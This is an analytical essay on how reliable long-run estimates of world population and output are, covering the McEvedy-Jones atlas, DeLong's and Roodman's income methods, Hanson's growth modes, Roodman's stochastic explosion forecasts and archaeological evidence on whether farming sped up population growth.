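| HYDE | 10,000 BC | The atlas, Maddison and Livi-Bacci |
| Roodman | 1 million BC | Deevey, then the atlas |

Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but they were not made independently. DeLong warns that their agreement does not show that they are correct, "just that they are the same". He found one large exception, by Kenneth Blaxter, whose figure for around 5000 BC is about eight times higher than the other estimates.

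Blaxter's estimate of 40 million people in 5000 BC, rather than the usual 5 million, would turn an acceleration in population growth into a slowdown. With 5 million, growth rose from 0.004% a year over the previous five thousand years to 0.07% a year over the next five thousand. With 40 million, it fell from 0.046% to 0.029% a year (author's arithmetic). Blaxter may well be wrong, but the consensus against him is weak evidence if its members copied one another.

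### Guinnane's critique of the atlas

Guinnane, an economist at Yale, argues that the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing on which to base a calculation for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but they printed figures for both.

Where McEvedy and Jones had no evidence, they often assumed a growth rate. Of the 82 countries with figures for both AD 1 and 1000, 35% have populations that exactly double. Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. In other cases, they started from the number of people they thought a given kind of economy could support. An economist who then uses these populations to measure economic success is partly measuring McEvedy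 and Jones's opinion of that economy.

McEvedy and Jones also chose some figures to fit a curve. They defended their total for AD 1, about 100 million below the agreed figure for AD 1000, by writing that it fitted better on the exponentially rising curve that everyone accepted. Smooth growth in their atlas may therefore reflect what they assumed. Garfinkel's doubts about acceleration before 1500 depend on the same AD 1 total.

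Guinnane discusses two ways economists have defended their use of the atlas. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor argue that no other source gives comparable figures for so many countries over 2,000 years. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, who used the atlas to study how the potato affected population, point out that random errors in the outcome being studied make a result less precise without biasing it. Guinnane accepts the statistical principle but denies that the atlas's errors are random, because it rounds large populations more coarsely than small ones and copies growth rates from one country to another.

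Some economists then added errors of their own. The atlas divides Africa into 12 regions, which Nunn and Qian split into 47 countries. When Guinnane drops the African countries created in this way, the potato's estimated effect is no longer distinguishable from zero. (When he drops such countries on every continent, the effect gets larger, which is hardly more reassuring.)

These examples concern individual countries. Their errors would cancel out in a world total only if they were largely independent, and McEvedy and Jones often gave neighbouring countries the same growth rate. Guinnane's critique is therefore nearly as damaging to the world totals before 1500 as to the national figures.

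Historians can make better estimates where records survive, and England and Wales are among the best-documented places in the world. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield worked back from the 1841 census there, using estimates of births, deaths and migration. They found that population fell by 0.07% a year between 1650 and 1700, whereas the atlas shows it growing by 0.26% a year.

### From people to dollars

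Estimating output also requires income per person. In 1995 Maddison published world averages for 1820 to 1992, and he later extended them back to AD 1. They are in "international dollars", which adjust for price differences between countries. Our World in Data publishes a current version, updated in July 2026, which combines Maddison's 2010 figures with the Maddison Project's 2023 database and recent official statistics. It also starts in AD 1, so estimates going back to the first farmers require another method.

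DeLong found one in Maddison's data. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher, with each extra percentage point of annual population growth corresponding to $1,165 of income. The Malthusian model predicts this, so DeLong ran the relation backwards, from population growth to income. His tables imply roughly

income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

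where $340 is his figure for one million BC, when growth was close to zero. If population grew by 0.1% a year, income was about $457.

For years before 1820, DeLong's output series uses a formula that estimates income from population growth, without any evidence about what people produced or earned. When population growth speeds up, the formula raises income as well, so output accelerates more than population does. A statistical model fitted to the series is therefore partly fitted to the results of this formula.

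In a passage added to Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper, DeLong writes that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air", but he then draws an inference from population growth. The population of well-fed settlers in the Americas grew by about 2.5% a year, roughly doubling every generation, while world population grew by only 0.07% a year from 5000 BC to 1345. He infers that most people in that period must have been short of food and other resources. This is good evidence that incomes were low, but it cannot show whether they were $400 or $500, or whether they were rising or falling.

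Roodman objects that DeLong's relation comes from the period when the Malthusian economy was breaking down. The method also failed a test against Maddison's later estimates. Maddison estimated that income fell from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. DeLong estimated that it rose from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years, then only to $512 by 1500.

Roodman instead sets income at $400 for 10,000 BC and earlier, and uses Maddison's figures for AD 1, 1000 and 1500, with some revisions for western Europe. In between, he assumes that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. From 10,000 BC to AD 1, this gives

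income per person = $400 × (population / 4 million)^0.041

Calculated output per person is $444 for 1000 BC, when the population was 50 million. Total output is then proportional to population raised to the power 1.041.

Roodman acknowledges that this method can get short periods wrong. Historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. But in his series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

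The choice of method affects how sharply growth seems to have accelerated, even though DeLong and Roodman use almost the same population figures (author's arithmetic):

| Growth of world output per year | AD 1 to 1000 | 1000 to 1500 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong | 0.065% | 0.10% | 1.6 times |
| Roodman | 0.043% | 0.17% | 3.9 times |

DeLong's series and the Maddison Project are the only long-run estimates of world growth that come close to best practice, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

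### A break in 1800 that DeLong added

DeLong's preferred series includes the extra factor of four for new products since 1800. He has a good reason to adjust for them, because standard measures ignore the value of having new kinds of things to buy. He would be very unhappy to receive his present income if he could spend it only on things that people already made in 1800. He estimated that about three quarters of world spending went on products that did not exist then, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by four.

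He spread the multiplication evenly over two centuries, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth every year after 1800 and nothing before (author's arithmetic):

| Growth of world output per year | 1750 to 1800 | 1800 to 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adjustment | 0.62% | 0.75% |
| With the adjustment | 0.62% | 1.44% |

Growth rises by about a fifth without DeLong's adjustment for new products and more than doubles with it. The benefits of new products are real, but their sudden start in 1800 is an assumption. Roodman notes that products also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and he leaves the adjustment out because he cannot measure those earlier improvements. Hanson uses the series that includes the adjustment, so his estimate of how suddenly industry arrived depends partly on a date that DeLong chose for convenience.

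### Half a million foragers or ten million

Hanson replaced Deevey's prehistoric figures with two newer estimates. His figure of about 10,000 people in two million BC comes from a genetic study by John Hawks and colleagues, and his figure of half a million in about 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Together with 4 million people in 10,000 BC, these estimates imply nearly steady growth, with population doubling every 221,000 years before 750,000 BC and every 247,000 years from then until 10,000 BC (author's arithmetic).

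But Weiss's figure seems to be a mistake. Roodman rechecked the calculation, which used an inhabited area of 34.5 million km² and a density of 0.28 people per km². Multiplying them gives 9.65 million people, about 19 times the half million in the paper. When Roodman wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed there was an error.

The table shows what happens to the steady foraging mode (author's arithmetic):

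| Prehistoric figures | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's, with 0.5 million in 750,000 BC | Doubles every 221,000 years | Doubles every 247,000 years |
| The same, with 9.65 million in 750,000 BC | Doubles every 126,000 years | Falls by 59% |
| Deevey's | Doubles every 233,000 years | Doubles every 158,000 years |

Hanson's figures are divided into two periods at 750,000 BC, and Deevey's at 300,000 BC. With a population estimate of 9.65 million, there is no steady growth mode, because population grows almost twice as fast as in Hanson's model and then shrinks for 740,000 years. With Deevey's figures, growth speeds up while everyone is still a forager, as the continuous view would predict.

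The population may not have been 9.65 million. If the mistake is in the density, half a million could be about right, since it would imply 0.014 people per km², close to Deevey's 0.012. But nobody can use the half-million figure to check a model until they know which part of the calculation is wrong. Hanson's average doubling time for foragers doesn't depend on that figure, but his claim that they grew at a steady rate does, because it is his only figure between the two endpoints.

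### What genes and bones can add

Genetic evidence avoids the circularity of the atlas, but it measures only the population that left descendants alive today. Hawks and colleagues infer a bottleneck about two million years ago, when that breeding population was small. Other groups of early humans may have lived at the same time and left no descendants. If the true total was 125,000 instead of 10,000, the average forager doubling time rises from about 230,000 years to about 400,000, and the speed-up from farming rises from about 250 times to about 440 (author's arithmetic).

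Hanson also quotes Hawks and colleagues as saying they "cannot reject" exponential growth from then until 10,000 BC, but with so little evidence, they might have been unable to reject many other histories too.

Skeletons offer a check on income that doesn't use population figures. In the 2014 reprint, DeLong cites research on height, which depends on childhood diet and disease. Adult men averaged about 63 inches (160 cm) in the pre-industrial past, compared with 69 inches (175 cm) both today and among the last foragers before farming. Heights show no consistent trend between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, which supports the assumption that farmers stayed poor.

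There is evidence against assigning foragers the same $400 income as the poorest farmers. But if foragers in 10,000 BC had incomes equivalent to $600, growth of world output up to AD 1 would fall only from 0.039% to 0.035% a year in Roodman's series (author's arithmetic). Even a large error in income barely changes the growth rate, because the period is so long and population rose 42-fold.

The dated finds that Garfinkel cites may eventually improve the population figures for individual regions. World totals will be harder to improve because the evidence is uneven. Even for North America north of Mexico just before European contact, Guinnane reports that scholars have only narrowed the range from 1.2–18 million people to 1.2–6.1 million.

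### Growth rates within the margins of error

HYDE's compilers give error ranges for their population figures, though not the probability that the truth lies inside them. Roodman reports them as ±100% in 10,000 BC, ±75% in AD 1, ±25% in 1700, ±5% in 1900 and ±1% from 2000. The first cannot be literally right, since it allows for a world with no people in it. Applied to the population figures in Roodman's series, the ranges still give a rough idea of how wrong the growth rates could be (author's arithmetic):

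| Period | Best estimate, per year | Slowest possible | Fastest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 0.017% | no limit |
| AD 1 to 1700 | 0.075% | 0.025% | 0.17% |
| 1700 to 2000 | 0.77% | 0.69% | 0.87% |

The modern acceleration is too large to be explained by errors in the early figures. Even if every error exaggerated it, population grew about four times as fast after 1700 as in the seventeen centuries before. Output accelerated more, because income per person also rose. The errors don't affect the finding that the richest countries have grown steadily since 1870, because it doesn't depend on the early figures.

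Forager populations also grew far more slowly than farming populations on average. Even if the human population had begun with only two people two million years ago and reached 8 million by 10,000 BC, the top of HYDE's range, its average doubling time would have been more than 90,000 years. The slowest growth in the table between 10,000 BC and AD 1 doubles the population every 4,200 years, more than twenty times as fast.

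Garfinkel was right to doubt that the evidence shows growth speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. HYDE's ranges for world population include 2 million people in 10,000 BC, 294 million in AD 1 and 603 million in 1700. With those figures, population growth slowed slightly, from 0.050% a year before AD 1 to 0.042% a year between AD 1 and 1700.

The evidence supports Hanson's three broad speeds of growth better than his claim that each era had its own steady rate. The sizes of the speed-ups are also very uncertain. Growth could have been anywhere from about twenty to several hundred times faster under farming than under foraging, so the close match between his speed-ups could easily be an accident of the data. His forecast of a doubling time of weeks depends on that match.

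## Which statistical model fits the record

Uncertain figures limit what any curve can show. The published results from Hanson and Roodman also seem to contradict each other, but both can be correct because they compared different models. Hanson found that exponential growth modes match the record far better than a hyperbola without shocks. Roodman found that a hyperbola with random shocks matches it far better than exponential growth at a single rate for all of history.

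### Hanson's eight parameters

A parameter is a number that a modeller can adjust to match the data, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit. Hanson fitted three curves to the logarithms of his 54 estimates of world product since two million BC (the parameter counts are the author's, from the formulas):

| Curve | Parameters | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, infinite in 2004 | 3: a size, an exponent and a date | 10% |
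| Sum of four exponentials | 8: four sizes and four growth rates | 1.8% |
| CES combination of three exponentials | 8: three sizes, three growth rates and two powers | 1.7% |

Christiano argues that a model with several exponentials should be penalised for its flexibility, since nobody would have guessed those particular dates and speeds before seeing the data. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for complexity, applies a penalty of about 4 points per parameter with 54 data points. Five extra parameters worsen the score by 20 points, while cutting the typical error from 10% to 1.8% improves it by about 185 (author's arithmetic). Exponential modes therefore win easily if the errors are independent. But the main errors in Hanson's fit are swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring points tend to be off in the same direction, and the 54 points contain much less information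 than the calculation assumes.

Hanson's percentage errors are also hard to interpret. World population was about 190 million in both AD 200 and AD 500, but a growth mode that doubles every 860 years grows by 27% over those 300 years. The sum of exponentials must miss at least one of those dates by around 10%, so an average error of 1.8% in world product looks impossible. Hanson may mean errors in the logarithm of world product, in which case the ranking of the three curves would still stand. But his sum of exponentials did not match world product itself to within 2%.

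In all three curves, output depends only on the date. If a plague kills a third of the population, each curve predicts the same output for the following century as it would have without the plague. In an economy whose growth depends on its size, the loss would slow growth for a long time.

### Kremer's regressions and shocks that compound

Kremer allowed for such losses by predicting each period's population growth from the population at its start, so the prediction after a plague begins from the smaller number. He fitted the model by least squares, which picks the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Roodman cites two of Kremer's estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22. The second uses data that stop in 1960 and has a standard error of 0.112. Both estimates are close to the doomsday equation's value of 1.

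Least squares still leaves out what a shock does within a period, and some of Kremer's periods last thousands of years. Suppose output starts out growing by 1% a year and B is 0.55. The table shows output after 150 years, depending on luck in the first year (author's arithmetic):

| Luck in the first year | Output after 150 years, compared with the original level |
|---|---|
| Output falls by 20% | 9 times |
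| No shock | 24 times |
| Output rises by 20% | 100 times |

A good shock adds far more to an economy than a bad shock of the same size takes away, because a larger economy also grows faster. Very high outcomes are therefore much more likely than a symmetrical bell curve would suggest. Kremer's regression adds one error to each period's growth, as if all the luck arrived at the end of the period and had no time to compound.

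### Roodman's model, step by step

Roodman's technical paper is dated June 2020, although he posted it on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. It adds two terms to the hyperbolic formula:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the familiar one, in which a larger economy grows faster. The second, δ, is a constant rate of decay or growth. The third is a new random shock at every instant, which changes the size of the economy and so affects all later growth. Mathematicians call such a process a diffusion. The model has four parameters, including one for the size of the shocks, which is half as many as Hanson's.

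Changing the variable from Y to Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that financial economists use, and its exact solution gives the probability of every possible level of output at any later date. For each pair of neighbouring dates, such as 1820 and 1870, Roodman calculates how probable the later figure was given the earlier one. He multiplies these probabilities together and chooses the parameters that make the whole record most probable. Because the shocks are continuous, the same equation works for gaps of ten years or five thousand.

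To test his method, he simulated histories with a known B of 0.552 and tried to recover that value. Least squares estimates typically varied by 0.136, and estimates from his method by 0.05. This shows that his method is precise if the model is true, but the simulations can't test whether the model is true because they were generated from it.

Roodman mildly prefers a fit to 35 figures for world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. It gives a B of 0.55 (standard error 0.05), about half of Kremer's value. Starting from the 2019 level, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the model's possible futures, and the chance that it never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* restates the forecast in finite terms, as a 50% chance that growth reaches 30% a year by 2043.

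The fit also decisively rejects exponential growth at a single average rate since farming began, but nobody in this debate believes in that model. The comparison did not include Hanson's sequence of exponential growth modes.

The value of B has an implication for research that looks doubtful today. In Roodman's theory, a number φ measures how the return on research spending changes as technology improves. If φ is zero, a given amount of spending always adds the same amount to technology, and if φ is negative, it adds less and less. He links the two numbers approximately by

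φ = 2B − 1/(2B)

A B of 0.55 makes φ about 0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But when Roodman adapts the method of Bloom and colleagues to US data for 1930 to 2015, he gets a φ of −3, which implies a B of only 0.15. Growth would still accelerate, but an economy growing by 3% a year would take about 220 years to reach infinity instead of 61 (author's arithmetic). The average over 12,000 years may therefore be a poor guide to how research works now.

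### Explosion dates from 2022 to 2175

The median date depends on which figures go into the model:

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Output since one million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
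| Preferred data, with early output much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, with early output much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, cut at 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's output figures, cut at 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| World income per person | 1.70 | 2028 |

Roodman uses one figure per decade because annual data include ordinary booms and recessions, which soon cancel out. Given annual data, the model would treat them as lasting shocks and underestimate B. The choice is reasonable, but it moves the date by 26 years, more than three times the eight-year standard error of his preferred date. Large errors in the ancient figures matter much less. Scaling the earliest output figures down to about a third, or up to almost three times their size, moves the date by only three or four years.

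The median date from DeLong's figures has already passed, but this does not clearly refute the forecast, since a median leaves half the probability for later years. A comparison within Roodman's own series is more informative. With data up to 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031, and with 19 more years of data it was 2047. The forecast therefore moved about ten months later for each year that passed (author's arithmetic).

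Some of the fits also have strange implications for the past. The one that starts in one million BC and uses annual modern figures gives a 98% chance that early humans' growth would never take off, and it did so in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman says this may be true, since only the descendants of a lucky species could be around to calculate the odds, but he also thinks the model may leave out too much. When the model is fit to income per person, growth explodes before 6000 BC in the typical simulated history, so the 2028 date deserves little weight.

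Population gives the latest date because birth rates fell sharply after the 1960s. Population is also a poor match for the theory, because the model assumes that the growing quantity supplies the resources for its own growth. This is more plausible for output than for population, whose growth also depends on the economy.

### When growth departed from the curve

The preferred parameters imply a growth rate for an economy of any size. The table applies them to the typical size of the world economy in each period, ignoring shocks, and compares the result with Roodman's data (author's arithmetic):

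| Period | Growth implied by the fit, per year | Actual growth, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 0.017% | 0.005% |
| 5000 to 1000 BC | 0.039% | 0.060% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1700 | 0.28% | 0.17% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| 1820 to 1913 | 0.81% | 1.4% |
| 1913 to 1960 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 1960 to 1980 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 1980 to 2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
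| 2000 to 2019 | 5.9% | 3.7% |

The formula fits impressively well for one with so few parameters. Growth rates differ by a factor of several hundred between the top and bottom of the table, and the fit is usually wrong by a factor of less than two. But the errors stay in the same direction for long periods. Growth was slower than the formula predicts from AD 1 to 1700, faster from 1700 to 1980, and slower again since then.

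Roodman tests for such runs. He ranks each observation by the share of the model's predictions that fall below it. If the model were right, the ranks would be spread evenly and in no particular order. The preferred fit passes the test for an even spread, though he warns that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a failure. It fails the test for random order, since a pattern this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The ranks climb through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall steadily from 1960.

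He also refits the model at each date using only earlier data, so the outcome can't influence its own prediction. This makes the pattern clearer, with output higher than predicted during the first century of industry and lower than predicted since 1960. The model's random shocks should be independent of one another, so a century of positive shocks followed by decades of negative ones suggests that something else changed.

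### Garfinkel and Roodman on what to test

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested the hyperbolic hypothesis as the claim that B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above zero. Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 would refute the first claim but support the second. He suggested that "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" would have been a better title for Garfinkel's document if the aim was to reject a B of 1.

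Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had started with B = 1 and only partly revised the document, so he tested one hypothesis on the population figures and another on the archaeological dates.

The two also had different aims. Garfinkel was mainly testing Kremer's theory, so he dropped the modern figures. Using population up to 1700, he estimated that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1, but it includes zero, which would mean no acceleration, and reaches almost as high as Roodman's estimate. Early population figures therefore count against the strong version of the hypothesis but provide very little evidence for or against the weaker one.

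Garfinkel gives the regression little weight because the data are poor and he assumed normally distributed errors instead of using Roodman's method. He said that with perfect data up to 1700, he would count the hypothesis as consistent with the record if the estimate of B were not significantly below 0.5. His result is close to that borderline.

Garfinkel agrees that throwing away the best data makes less sense for forecasting, but he doubts the forecasts for another reason. When a growth rate has recently risen a lot, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits acceptably. But he thinks the true explanation is usually a one-time change, in which case extending the hyperbola gives bad predictions.

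Roodman replies that critics should say exactly how they expect the errors to behave. Otherwise, he argues, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline "fits" the history of population, because any difference can be attributed to error. Once the expected errors are specified, a bad model can be recognized because it misses in the same direction many times in a row. Garfinkel conceded that he had never said what would count as confirmation.

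Roodman's own model is also weak by this standard, as he admits. He asked whether the apparent revolutions could be noise around a smooth acceleration and concluded that, within his model, they could not. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, it assigned a probability of only about one in ten to output as high as that of 1820. That result alone is weak evidence, but the long runs of errors support the same conclusion. He told Garfinkel that growth may well accelerate in episodes and that he puts significant weight on all of them being in the past.

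Roodman is still dissatisfied with the episodic alternative. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that the seeds of industry already existed two million years ago and only needed time to grow large enough to notice. He knows of no simple theory in which the present state of the economy determines when the next episode begins. Hanson suggests that new modes need an economy of a certain size, which is a start toward such a theory, but his fitted formula does not include this requirement.

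### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Roodman's series has only 24 figures between 10,000 BC and 1700. Between 5000 BC and 1700, output grew by an average of 0.08% a year, close to Hanson's rate for farming. In three of the four periods in the table that cover those years, this constant rate is closer to actual growth, in percentage points, than the smooth curve is. The comparison somewhat favours the constant rate, because it is the average for those years, while the curve has to fit the whole record. Even so, the farming-era figures do not clearly favour acceleration over steady growth with large fluctuations.

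The data from before 1700 are too poor to show whether growth followed one smooth process or a series of separate modes, and more figures of the same kind would not help much. A century-by-century series would still contain only one transition to farming and one to industry. A smooth process with long-lasting shocks can produce a few bursts that look like separate modes, and a gradual change of mode, such as the industrial one in Hanson's CES formula, can look like a smooth curve for hundreds of years.

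The accounts differ over recent decades, which have the best data. If growth were still hyperbolic, the growth rate would keep rising as the economy expands, but it has not done so since 1980. This favours a completed jump or a smooth acceleration that has stopped over an acceleration that is still under way, but it does not show which of the first two happened.

### The forecast since 2019

Roodman's preferred fit implies growth of about 7% a year at the 2019 level of output, but growth in his data was 2.9% that year. If output followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, it would be 68% larger in 2026 than in 2019, and growth would have risen to 8.6% a year (author's arithmetic).

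Actual growth has been far below this, at slightly more than 3% a year according to the IMF. Even if the world economy had grown by 3.5% every year since 2019, with no pandemic recession in 2020, it would be only 27% larger in 2026 than in 2019.

Seven years of growth this slow is not decisive evidence against the model, because the model allows for large shocks. It gives growth that slow or slower a chance of about one in five. If growth stays at 3% a year until 2035, the model would give a result that low a chance of about one in twenty (author's arithmetic, taking Roodman's estimates as exact).

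## Whether farming made growth faster

Hanson's forecast treats farming as a change that permanently made growth about 250 times faster. Average growth rose a lot around the time farming began, but averages over thousands of years can't show whether farming caused the rise or whether the faster growth lasted. Archaeologists have looked for answers in skeletons, radiocarbon dates and DNA.

### A larger population or faster growth

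Farming can feed more people on the same land without making population grow faster in the long run. Suppose the people of a region take up farming, their numbers rise tenfold over 2,000 years, and growth then stops because the land is full. During the rise, population grows by 0.115% a year. The table compares this region with one where growth continues at that rate (author's arithmetic):

| Years since farming began | Population if growth stops | Population if growth continues |
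|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |

For the region where growth stops, the first and last figures alone give an average growth rate of 0.023% a year. This is about 75 times the usual estimate for foragers, so it would look like a new growth mode, even though there had been no growth for 8,000 years.

In the Malthusian model, growth would stop because a given level of technology supports only so many people. If β is two thirds, technology that is 2.15 times as good supports ten times as many people (author's arithmetic). Once the population reaches that size, growth again depends on how fast technology improves. Farming could therefore raise the growth rate permanently only if it also made later improvements come faster.

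In the population figures Roodman uses, the world had roughly 150 times as many people in 1700 as in 10,000 BC. A single tenfold rise is not enough to explain that increase, so farmers must have kept spreading to new land, finding better methods, or both.

### More births per woman

Cemeteries provide the clearest evidence that farming affected population. A growing population has many children relative to older adults, so children make up a larger share of its dead. The researcher Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel divided the number of people who died between the ages of 5 and 19 by the number who died at 5 or older. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* describes this ratio as a good predictor of growth and fertility.

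Bocquet-Appel (2011), in *When the world's population took off*, reports that the ratio rose abruptly when people began to farm, and estimates that women had about two more children each. In *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions*, he finds the change in data from 200 cemeteries and in records of recent societies, and attributes it to mothers having more energy once they stopped moving from camp to camp. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* gives a larger increase for the Levant, from 4.5 to 10 births per woman.

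Downey, Bocaege and colleagues repeated the analysis with 101 European cemeteries in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014). They dated each cemetery relative to the arrival of farming in its area. The typical share of young people among the dead rose from 16% before farming to 27% afterwards. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although they had few skeletons from the last centuries of foraging.

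But more births do not necessarily mean faster growth. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, note that cemeteries cannot show how much mortality changed. They calculate that, at the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, women need an average of 4.11 births for population to grow by 0.04% a year. An average of 4.15 births would double that rate. Two extra births per woman, with death rates unchanged, would raise it to about 1.5% a year, and population would grow a thousandfold in less than 500 years (author's arithmetic).

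Growth this fast cannot have lasted, so deaths must have risen too, as Bocquet-Appel's own theory predicts. According to *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, he expects the population to grow by 1% to 2% a year at first, until new diseases, poorer diets, less breastfeeding and heavier work raise the death rate enough to stop growth. His evidence is therefore good support for a burst of growth, but not for a lasting growth mode.

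### Counting radiocarbon dates

Laboratories can estimate the age of old charcoal, seeds and bones because living things absorb radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die. A larger population leaves more of this material behind, so the estimates Garfinkel cites use the number of dated finds as a proxy for population size. Because every date is uncertain, archaeologists spread each one across the years it could belong to, then add up the results. They also correct for the greater loss of older material. If the logarithm of the total rises in a straight line, the slope is the population growth rate.

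Zahid and colleagues estimated population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. The population grew by about 0.04% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. Other researchers had found a similar rate in Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm. Zahid and colleagues conclude that climate or human biology controlled long-run growth, and that farming did not speed it up. Bettinger found their study compelling in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016).

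Downey and colleagues used 8,023 dates from 24 European regions and concluded that farming dramatically increased growth. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest:

| Population | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado, 13,000 to 6,000 years ago | 0.041% |
| North America, 13,000 to 800 years ago | 0.05% |
| World, 12,000 to 2,000 years ago | 0.043% |
| European farmers, first 420 years | 0.172% |
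| European farmers, next 840 years | −0.024% |
| European farmers, all 1,260 years | 0.041% |

The last row is the author's calculation from the two rows above it. Europe's farming population roughly doubled and then fell by about a fifth, so its average growth rate over the whole cycle matches that of American foragers. The exact match is partly luck, because the average depends on which date is chosen as the end of the cycle. But a population can grow quickly for a short time and still grow slowly on average over the long run.

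Other regions had similar cycles. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* shows radiocarbon dates becoming more common from 8,100 years ago, peaking six centuries later and then declining for about a thousand years. For part of China's Central Plains, *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* describes growth from 6000 to 5600 BC, a decline until about 4400 BC, rapid growth after 3500 BC and another decline after 2800 BC. Yet the number of settlements across northern China rose almost exponentially over the whole period, which suggests farming populations could keep growing through repeated setbacks.

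### How far the dates can be trusted

Archaeologists' dates are not a random sample of the past. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) found many dates from southern Asia between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago but none before or after, and suspected that this reflected research priorities rather than population. They used only the eight of 17 world regions that seemed least affected by such problems.

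A date may also represent a different number of people before and after farming. Downey and colleagues estimate that a farming settlement had two to eight times as many people as a forager one. If the method counts both settlements equally, it misses a large rise in population when people start to farm, even if it measures growth correctly before and after.

Converting radiocarbon years to calendar years creates further errors, which Zahid and colleagues think produced several of the short spikes in their data. The correction for lost material matters less, since their estimate of growth would be 0.053% a year without it. Their margin of error is only 0.003 percentage points, but it does not cover the possibility that the amount of datable material each person left changed over time.

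Downey and colleagues checked the dates against the cemetery ratio and found a correlation of about 0.86. This is encouraging, but two smoothed curves that both rise when farming arrives will correlate strongly even if they differ in the details. The world figure in the table is a weaker check than Zahid and colleagues suggest, because it comes from HYDE, whose early population figures largely repeat older guesses.

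The forager population that Zahid and colleagues studied in Wyoming may also have grown unusually fast, because people had only recently settled the Americas and the climate had just improved. Its growth rate of 0.04% a year cannot have applied to most of prehistory. If the world's population had grown that fast until it reached a billion in 1800, only a few people would have been alive 50,000 years ago, and Zahid and colleagues accept that there were more. Average growth over the previous two million years must have been far slower. So growth did accelerate, as Hanson claims, but the acceleration may have begun with the end of the ice age instead of with farming.

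Newer studies focus on what happened locally when farmers arrived. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*, which accounts directly for sampling and calibration errors, finds that population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed considerably about 100 years after the first evidence of rice farming. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 2% a year for Kyushu after this change, about fifty times the long-run rate in Wyoming.

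In their own model, farmers and foragers compete for the same land, and foragers disappear after an average of about 340 years in eastern Iberia, 520 in Kyushu and 740 in Denmark. The estimates for each region rest on only 58 to 102 dates and include immigration in the farmers' growth rate. Ancient DNA shows that farming spread rapidly through Denmark because farmers moved in. A farming population can therefore grow very quickly in one place while total population grows much more slowly.

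Lima and colleagues find that growth sped up as populations became larger and later slowed, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. This fits the population-technology feedback, and their cases include Australia, where people did not farm. But they chose to analyze periods of expansion, and almost any rise from a low level to a high one will speed up and then slow down. Their result supports repeated bursts of growth better than a single acceleration caused by farming.

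### Growth inferred from DNA

People inherit mitochondrial DNA from their mothers, and it mutates at a roughly known rate. Researchers can therefore use the differences between two people's mitochondrial DNA to estimate when their most recent shared ancestor in the female line lived. In a small population, most lines of descent lead back to a shared ancestor within fairly few generations, so if many lines meet at about the same time, the population was probably small then and grew afterwards.

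Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011) used this method on 425 people, separating lineages associated with farmers from those associated with hunter-gatherers. According to their abstract, which Khan quotes in full in *Europeans as Middle Eastern farmers*, farming led to growth five times as fast as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. They date one expansion in West Africa to about 4,600 years ago, close to the start of farming there. They also find an expansion that began about 38,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed.

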